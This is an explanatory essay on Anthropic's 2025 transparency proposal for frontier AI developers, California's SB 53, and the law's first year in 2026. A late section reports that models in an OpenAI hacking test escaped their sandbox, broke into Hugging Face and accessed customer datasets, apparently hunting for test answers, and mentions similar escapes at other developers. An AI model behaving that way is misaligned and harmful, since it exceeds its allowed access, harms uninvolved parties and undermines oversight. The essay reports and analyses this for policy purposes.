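# Anthropic's 2025 transparency framework for frontier AI developers

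## What Anthropic proposed in July 2025 and why

Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude AI models. On 7 July 2025 it proposed a law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The largest of these developers would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the gravest risks of their models. They would also have to publish a summary of safety tests with each new model. It would be illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework. The law would not require models to reach a set level of safety or get official approval before release.

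Anthropic's announcement, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), offered the framework to federal, state and foreign legislators. It linked to a two-page outline in numbered clauses, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which contains most of the detail. A law of this kind relies on public disclosure, where other industries rely on inspectors and licences. Californian politicians and scholars had spent the previous year arguing over whether disclosure is enough.

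### Background

Anthropic already did voluntarily much of what it wanted to make compulsory. It published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Anthropic's October 2024 post *The case for targeted regulation* explains that the policy has an if-then structure, in which the company measures what each model can do and must strengthen its safeguards once a model crosses a set capability threshold. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft also adopted frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, finds that these frameworks have much in common. Developers commit to protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, adding safeguards at deployment, and halting work if their safeguards fall short.

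The companion document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report the tests it ran, their results and the safeguards it applied. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the two fit together. In February 2025, Anthropic warned in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the safeguards it reserves for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. In May, it disclosed in the card for Claude Opus 4 that it had added those safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them. An outsider could follow the reasoning from one card to the next but could not check it. Anthropic had conceded in October 2024 that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify that any AI company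 was following its own policy.

California lawmakers had already tried to enact a stronger law in 2024, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would also have needed the ability to switch those models off. The bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field.

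Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by cost and size. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill put strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He did not object to regulation itself, and wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. A month later, Anthropic said the bill had been positive overall but imperfect, and had failed to win enough support.

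Newsom then asked three scholars to lead a working group on what California should do instead. Its final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, came out on 17 June 2025, three weeks before Anthropic's proposal, and took "trust but verify" as its motto. The report argued that because developers know their technology best, the state should make them publish what they know, and outsiders should be able to check it. It drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies, whose internal research on the harm their products did stayed out of public view for years. It also cited a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. They averaged 47% on disclosing risks and 31% on disclosing what they did to reduce them.

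The working group backed mandatory disclosure but did not think it would be enough alone. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency is "often insufficient" without some means of verification, and developers can disclose only what they have found out. The report therefore also recommended independent third-party evaluation, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

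Washington was debating whether states could legislate on AI at all. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's budget bill. States that kept enforcing such laws risked losing federal broadband money, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. Supporters wanted to spare companies from having to follow different rules in each state. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, PBS reported. Forty state attorneys general and most Republican governors opposed the moratorium.

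Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June. He argued that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). He called the moratorium shortsighted and overbroad (Edwards, 2025, *In 10 years, all bets are off*) and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. A five-year compromise failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The law blog Inside Privacy noted that Congress could still return to the idea.

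That left the states free to act and the country without a federal rule. The administration was, in the words of Axios (2025), "not interested in strict rules". A disclosure law was about the mildest measure available, and Anthropic wrote its version so that either the federal government or a state could adopt it.

### Whom and what the law would cover

Anthropic defines a frontier developer by a combination of computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, annual revenue, and research and development. The outline sets no numerical threshold for any of these. In the announcement, Anthropic gives examples from internal discussion of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. It invites start-ups to comment. It gives no figure for computing power, although the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 training FLOP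 (arithmetic operations used to train a model) and a since-rescinded order of President Biden's used 10^26.

The money thresholds are meant to spare small firms, but a small firm can also build an influential and risky model. Bommasani and colleagues advised against generic thresholds based on company size for this reason, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A spending test helps somewhat, because the law would still cover a laboratory with vast investment and no sales. However, a firm that built a dangerous model cheaply would be exempt, however well the model scored on evaluations. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047. To address this weakness, Anthropic proposed that legislators review the thresholds periodically.

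The proposed law would cover only catastrophic risks. Anthropic's outline lists two kinds: threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and significant harm from models that act autonomously against the intentions of their developers and users. The outline gives no figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic, whereas SB 53, the California law that followed, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

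The definition leaves out hacking by people with a model's help. This is a little surprising, because Anthropic had reported in October 2024 that its models could already help with a broad range of offensive hacking tasks. The announcement does say that the risks "must include" the two kinds, so a legislature could add a third. The omission looked like a mistake by June 2026, when Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, named cybersecurity as the field where frontier models had already shown "very real risks".

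### What developers would have to write and publish

Anthropic called the safety framework that the law would require a Secure Development Framework, or SDF. A covered company would have to "develop and follow" one before deploying a model. At a minimum the document would have to:

- identify the models it applies to;
- describe how the company plans to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, including its standards, capability evaluations and mitigations;
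- address how the company may change the document;
- name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for it;
- describe how employees can raise concerns internally, and what protects them from retaliation.

The company would also have to confirm separately, before deployment, that it had put the SDF into practice, and keep copies of every version for at least five years. An attorney general trying to show that a company lied about its commitments would need the version in force at the time. The record-keeping duty covers only the SDF and its updates, so a company could discard the raw test records behind a system card.

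The list sets no minimum standard for the plan. A developer that promised to withhold any model that gives a novice real help with a pathogen would comply, and so would one that promised only to take test results into account. Anthropic had already warned in an October 2024 post that under transparency alone "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". It argued then that regulation should also push companies toward effective policies, for instance by letting regulators specify the threats a policy must address or the standard it must meet, but it left this out of the July 2025 proposal.

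Each company would post its SDF on its public website, along with a self-certification of compliance that no auditor would sign. A system card would be due whenever the company deployed a new model or added a substantial new capability to an existing one. The card would summarize the tests, the results and the mitigations that the SDF called for. Companies could redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything whose disclosure would materially endanger public safety or the security of the model, but they would have to mark and briefly justify each omission. "Confidential business information" is a broad category, and the outline gives no official the right to read the unredacted text.

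The outline also requires a system card only at deployment, so on a plain reading, a model that a company used only internally would not need one. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that keeping control of a model could be difficult during training and inside the company too. The outline doesn't require anyone to report accidents, although the working group had recommended this.

### Penalties, and how the law would protect whistleblowers

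The three-line enforcement section would prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about compliance with the SDF and authorize the attorney general to seek civil penalties for material violations. Companies would have a "right to cure", which gives them 30 days to correct a violation before facing penalties. The section doesn't specify the size of the penalties, when the 30 days begin, or whether a company could cure a lie by correcting it.

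It is not entirely clear what would count as a violation. If companies must "follow" their SDF, then departing from it should itself be an offence. But the announcement emphasises lying, so that enforcement would focus on "purposeful misconduct". Self-certification narrows the difference, because a company that departs from its SDF and still certifies compliance has made a false statement. If a company admits the departure, it has not lied, and whether it would face a penalty depends on how a legislature worded the duty to follow the SDF.

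Anthropic presented the ban on false statements as a protection for whistleblowers. It was meant to fill a gap in laws against retaliation, which mostly protect people who report a breach of law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), California's Labor Code shields an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a law. In an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former staff of AI companies complained that such protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Bommasani and colleagues observed that a company might break no law by releasing a model in violation of its own safety policy.

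Suppose a developer's SDF promises that before every release the company will test whether the model can help someone build biological weapons. Managers skip the test, release the model and certify that the company has complied. An engineer who knows this tells the attorney general. Without Anthropic's proposed law, the engineer has reported a breach of company policy and may have no protection against dismissal. Under the proposed law, the false certification is illegal, so the engineer has reported a violation of law and the existing ban on retaliation applies, without the need for a new whistleblower statute. The proposal depends heavily on this protection because it has no inspectors, and employees are best placed to compare a company's public statements with its conduct.

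The protection covers only reports about the company's own promises. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous has no violation to report if the company has kept every commitment it published. The same is true if the SDF never mentions the danger, or describes it too vaguely for any statement about it to be false. A developer with a weak SDF would therefore face less risk of being reported by its staff than one with a demanding SDF, when it should face more.

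Other remedies were available. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that lawmakers might protect good-faith reports about risk even if no one had broken a law. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which LawAI, a legal research institute, describes as a bipartisan attempt to fill gaps in existing law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that federal securities law already gives some protection to employees of publicly traded companies whose disclosures involve shareholder fraud. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded at the time.

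### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's first argument for requiring only disclosure was that fixed technical standards would go out of date, because evaluation methods become obsolete "within months". The working group's report lends this some support, describing current techniques as "nascent and ad hoc". This is a good argument against a statute that prescribes particular tests, but a much weaker one against letting an outsider check the tests a company chooses to run. Anthropic itself had asked in October 2024 for "some mechanism to verify the accuracy" of what companies publish. In the July proposal, that mechanism was reduced to the company's own certification, backed by the threat of a penalty and the chance that an employee would speak up.

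Anthropic also did not want to burden start-ups whose models posed little risk, so its framework exempted them. The burden on large developers would be light because they already wrote such documents. For the same reason, the law would at first change little at the companies it covered, except any that had published nothing.

Anthropic still argued for legislation because companies could stop doing what they did voluntarily. A statute would ensure that disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful". In December 2025, Anthropic added that competition might also tempt a company to quietly drop its commitments. The law would require companies to keep publishing but let each one change what it published.

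A disclosure law would have made revisions to a company's safety policy public without preventing them. Anthropic later made such a revision to its own policy, the RSP. Version 2.2 was in force when the company made its proposal. Version 3.0 followed in February 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and dropped the company's commitment to pause under certain conditions. The research centre GovAI was at first rather negative about the change, according to its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but warmed to the new version on a closer reading, partly because Anthropic had added regular risk reports and was not lowering any existing safeguard.

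The last reason was that people disagreed about whether and when AI models could cause a catastrophe, and the evidence in published frameworks and system cards would help lawmakers decide whether they needed to do more. A year later, Amodei explained that because the risks were still unclear, detailed rules might have produced pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. I think that is a sound argument for going step by step.

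But the evidence would come from companies with a stake in the decision, and would cover only the dangers they thought to look for.

Anthropic presented its proposals as temporary. It referred to "interim steps" for the months or years that governments, industry and academics would need to agree on safety standards, and to a "practical first step". In neither document did Anthropic give a date for the next step or specify what finding would show that disclosure was no longer enough. Eleven months later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is not sufficient for advanced AI".

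## How the proposal was received and how it compares with California's SB 53

### First reactions

The proposal drew little public response in July 2025, and most coverage only described it. Axios called transparency a light-touch approach to policy. QOSHE's *Anthropic proposes transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025), a repost of a story in The Hill, repeated Anthropic's description of its rules as "lightweight and flexible".

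The technology newsletter The Deep View was one of the few outlets to evaluate the framework. *Fight to make frontier AI less secretive* described it as an attempt to formalize what the leading companies already did. The newsletter still thought the law worth having, because a company can drop a voluntary practice when a rival pulls ahead. OpenAI had recently said that it would consider releasing a high-risk model if a competitor had already released one. The newsletter liked self-certification less, comparing it to oil companies writing their own environmental reports. It preferred outside auditors but conceded it was hard to say who would qualify.

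Eric Gastfriend of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told the newsletter that it was "nice to see a concrete plan coming from industry". In his experience, chief executives asked for regulation and then opposed every specific bill. Anthropic soon had a specific bill to support or oppose, California's SB 53.

### How SB 53 became a disclosure law

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), six months before Anthropic published its framework. The bill at first dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. On 8 July, Wiener amended it to also require large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

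The change came the day after Anthropic's announcement, but nothing on record shows that the announcement caused it. In its analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced the new duties to the report of Governor Newsom's working group. The committee credited Anthropic with one detail. Wiener had agreed to limit the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a threshold the committee described as "recently referenced by Anthropic".

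The committee's amendments made the bill considerably stronger than Anthropic's proposal. Starting in 2030, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether a developer had followed its framework. The auditor would also have listed any passages that were too unclear to assess for compliance. The committee compared letting developers audit themselves to letting students grade their own exams, and it chose 2030 to give an AI auditing industry time to grow. Penalties would have ranged from $10,000 for a minor, unknowing violation to $10 million for a repeated, knowing one that put lives at risk.

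In early September the legislature took much of this out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its second analysis that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed the audits, reduced the top penalty to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. Developers would no longer have to publish their assessments of models used only inside the company, and would send the state confidential summaries instead. The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a large developer. The theft of a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident only if it caused death or injury.

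Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last of these amendments. Anthropic (2025) still preferred a federal law but wrote that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It asked for three improvements:

- a better way to decide which models the law covers, since a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful ones;
- more detail from developers about their tests, evaluations and mitigations;
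- a power for regulators to update the rules as the technology changes.

The legislature had just moved away from what Anthropic wanted on two points. It had dropped the July text's requirement that developers describe their protocols "in specific detail", along with the attorney general's power to revise the bill's scope. Anthropic did not ask the legislature to restore the audit requirement, although in October 2024 it had wanted some way to verify what companies publish. KQED reported that Amodei said the bill could go further but struck a good balance.

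The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What the two texts require

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

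| | Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No fixed figure; examples of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending | Over 10^26 training FLOP; for the full duties, also over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Documents | Public SDF, self-certification, and a system card at deployment | Large developers: public framework, reviewed yearly, and a report with each new model that summarizes risk assessments. Others: a basic report |
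| Incident reports | None | To the state Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Internal deployment | No separate duty | Large developers: the framework must cover it, and the state receives confidential summaries of risk assessments, by default every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Existing law, which would apply because lying about compliance becomes illegal | New protection for staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; existing law for other employees |
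| Penalties | Civil penalties of unstated size, with 30 days to cure | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only, with no right to cure |

The most important difference is in what counts as a violation. Anthropic's outline did not make clear whether a company would be penalized for breaking its own SDF if it admitted doing so. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the penalty section lists failure to comply as a violation separate from false statements.

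Under SB 53, a company that promises in its safety framework to test whether each of its models can help with biological weapons owes a penalty if it releases one without the test, even if it publicly discloses this. The law excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but there is no such exception for breaking the framework.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk itself. A company with a vague framework could therefore break the law by playing down a danger the framework never mentions.

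The company still decides what to promise in its framework. The statute lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, the use of outside evaluators and the security of model weights, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. Making the promises binding also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. The auditor in the July bill would have pointed out passages too vague to check, but the final law doesn't require anyone to do this. A company may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

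*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, points out that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. If a developer followed a weak framework and its model then caused a disaster, any claim for the damage would have to rest on other law.

SB 53 has a gap on hacking too, because it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The July version had also covered models that assist in an attack. Like Anthropic's proposal, SB 53 excludes the most common case, a human hacker who uses a model as a tool, from its definition of catastrophic risk.

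### Who can safely report a danger

SB 53 partly fixes a weakness in Anthropic's approach to whistleblowers. The July proposal would have protected employees only if they reported a broken law. SB 53 also protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. This protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

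Critics could argue that this definition protects too few people. The July version had included contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that after the September cuts, the section did not protect outside auditors or red-teamers (people hired to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it). Many developers rely on them for safety tests.

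Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. That law now protects a salesperson who reports that the company skipped a promised test, but it does not clearly protect a salesperson who reports a grave danger if the company's framework omits that danger and the company has not lied about it.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that existing law was enough, and that people could disagree about what counted as a substantial danger, especially in research. Their concern about the wording is fair, though it is hard to see how a law could protect warnings about new risks without leaving some room for judgment.

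### Three developers

The thresholds matter as much as the duties. Consider three invented developers, none of which has affiliates:

| Developer | Annual revenue | Research spending | Training FLOP | July example cutoffs | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 million | $300 million | 2 × 10^26 | Passes on revenue | Frontier developer, but not large |
| B | $3 billion | Any | 5 × 10^25 | Passes on revenue | Not covered |
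| C | $50 million | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Passes on research spending | Frontier developer, but not large |

All three exceed Anthropic's example cutoffs from July and would have to publish an SDF and system cards if those cutoffs were the only test. But none is a large frontier developer under SB 53, so they don't have to publish a safety framework or test results.

A and C still have lighter duties. With each new frontier model, they must publish a basic report that gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. The report doesn't have to cover how dangerous the model is. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against covered employees. But the statute's civil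 penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so A would face no fine under the act for hiding an incident. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue.

B has no obligations under SB 53, despite its $3 billion in revenue, because its model used only half the threshold amount of compute. The model would exceed the European Union's lower threshold, but under SB 53 it isn't covered however capable it is. Anthropic raised this problem in the first of its three requests. The statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

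The fines are small for companies that the full law covers. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and about 0.014% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $7 billion a year by October 2025. The July version's top penalty of $10 million would have been 10% of revenue for a company at its $100 million threshold, but it applied only to the worst repeat offences.

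The trade groups called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The law requires the amount to depend on the severity of the violation. The maximum applies to each violation, so fines for repeated breaches would add up. Even so, a fine of this size would hardly deter a company from releasing a valuable model early. Damage to its reputation or the prospect of stricter laws would probably matter more.

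### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI, attacked Anthropic on X. He was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, who had shared an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," Sacks wrote, in a post quoted in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he believed was damaging start-ups.

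Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks repeated the charge the following August. As Fortune (2026) explained it, Anthropic would supposedly frighten the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, and so eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, publicly defended the company. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had supported this exemption and "proposed an early version of it". He added that it made no sense for Anthropic to harm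 start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

The argument about customers is weak because Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to shut out start-ups that build competing models, not those that buy access to Claude. Amodei also overstated the exemption, since companies like A and C have duties under SB 53. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that the threshold spares them.

But the exemption mostly supports Amodei's argument. A start-up that trains no frontier model has no duties under SB 53, and one that does train such a model mostly has to publish basic facts about it. These requirements seem unlikely to drive anyone out of business. The trade groups that wanted the bill amended complained that it focused on large developers and left out small ones whose models might be just as risky, nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint.

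Sacks would have a somewhat better case against the July proposal, because its example cutoffs would have put A and C under the full rules. But Anthropic had invited start-ups to comment on those figures, and it later backed a revenue threshold five times as high. Anthropic may have gained something from SB 53, since it already wrote most of the required documents and a large competitor that published less would have more work to do. Any such advantage would be over other companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and it would not keep start-ups out.

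The record also does not support the claim that Anthropic was principally responsible, at least for SB 53. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, Wiener introduced it months before Anthropic's proposal, and Anthropic endorsed it only in the last week that the legislature considered it. The risk to small developers would come from later laws. SB 53's findings state that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

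### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the framework covers cyber offence, the four kinds of weapons in the July proposal, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. Cyber offence was not on Anthropic's July list of risks. The framework also sorts model capabilities into tiers and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

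Anthropic now has two documents. The Frontier Compliance Framework is for complying with SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had likened to the proposed Secure Development Framework in July, remains a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

On a plain reading of the statute, Anthropic would owe a penalty for failing to follow the FCF, but not for breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP, unless it also made a misleading statement about that promise. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since a company might promise less in its RSP if every line could lead to a fine. But it means the law does not bind Anthropic to its most ambitious commitments.

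In the same post, Anthropic again called for a federal transparency law to make the rules consistent across the country. It repeated the main points of its July framework and added one, a ban on companies punishing employees who raise concerns about violations. It still described the offence as lying about compliance. Its list of core tenets did not include incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments or a penalty for failing to follow a framework, all of which SB 53 was about to require.

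The post did not say whether the federal law should override California's. A federal statute that followed Anthropic's list and preempted state law could leave developers with fewer obligations than they had under SB 53.

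## What the first year of mandatory disclosure showed

California's experience with SB 53 in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of Anthropic's July 2025 outline. It is an imperfect test because SB 53 is stricter. Mainly, SB 53 clearly penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks and requires reports to the state on incidents and in-house models.

The results are therefore better evidence of where Anthropic's framework would fail than of where it would succeed. Anthropic's milder version would probably have missed any danger that SB 53 failed to reveal, but any good SB 53 did may have come from a requirement that Anthropic left out. Although the two texts cover different companies, this matters little here because the main disputes of 2026 concerned OpenAI, which is large enough to be covered by both.

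### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first public allegation came within six weeks. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

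OpenAI replied that the model did not need those safeguards. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it published when it released the model. According to the card, the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework's wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

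Even OpenAI's reading requires a judgment about whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI decided that it did not, based on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without access to the model and the test records.

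To establish a breach, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had misread its own sentence or that its experts had misjudged the model. Good faith would not be a defence, but any fine would be small, and OpenAI could reword the sentence before its next release. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating.

In September the Midas Project made a complaint that is easier to check. OpenAI had by then published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. As Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI undertook in it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk:

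- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

Each model would get a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would call for particular safeguards. OpenAI published the document in May. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of the three system cards gave any tiers.

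OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had tested the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach, and had rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control. Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the cards, but it is harder to know whether OpenAI assigned them privately or never did the work.

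OpenAI, like Anthropic, now has one framework that it treats as its real safety policy and another that it wrote for regulators. The September complaint shows that a company can test a model thoroughly under the first and still fail to do something it promised in the second.

Both allegations came from a small nonprofit reading public documents, which is how a disclosure law should work. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought OpenAI had little excuse "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Without the published frameworks, he would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's releases, but the law gave him no way to get an answer.

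### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and put them in a supposedly isolated environment. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for the test answers. They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to the test.

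Bommasani and colleagues had warned in 2025 that developers can disclose only what they have found out. For several days, OpenAI could not disclose what its models had done because it did not know.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, even after the company knew about it. The law counts an event as a critical safety incident mainly if it causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materializes. A break-in that exposes a few datasets falls far short of that. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but not during an evaluation designed to bring out such behavior. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue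 AI hacks* that the state agreed the hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

Excluding evaluations is reasonable because a company that tests its models hard will see a lot of alarming behavior, and having to report all of it would penalize companies for testing carefully. But the exclusion makes sense only if the behavior stays inside the test. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but not to leave the test environment, and Hugging Face had never agreed to take part.

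Any report would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. Anthropic's 2025 outline would not have informed the public either, because it did not require incident reports, and one of the models involved was unreleased and so did not need a system card.

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role in the break-in on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. Because of that timing, OpenAI's announcement gives only some support to the case for voluntary disclosure. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards. KQED pointed out that other developers may have had incidents they did not disclose.

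On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that no other major AI company had yet asked for changes to the law, and that OpenAI had supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers.

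This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not clearly cover a model that escapes without attacking anyone or one that takes over the developer's own systems. Either could be an early warning of something worse. OpenAI separately asked for stronger security throughout a model's development, which might help with those cases. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that the changes might not pass in time.

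Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was a strong law but that the work was not done. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded more transparency from the company, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

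The California Attorney General sued OpenAI under two older laws rather than SB 53. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, describes the same two claims.

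SB 53 could still apply indirectly, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on the breach of another statute. The complaint's opening allegations are that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards, not that it breached another statute.

The penalties sought also come from the older law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts them at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and refers to more than 80 incidents. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. A court might count differently, such as by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give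 up any profits from the alleged violations, and this seems to be his main aim.

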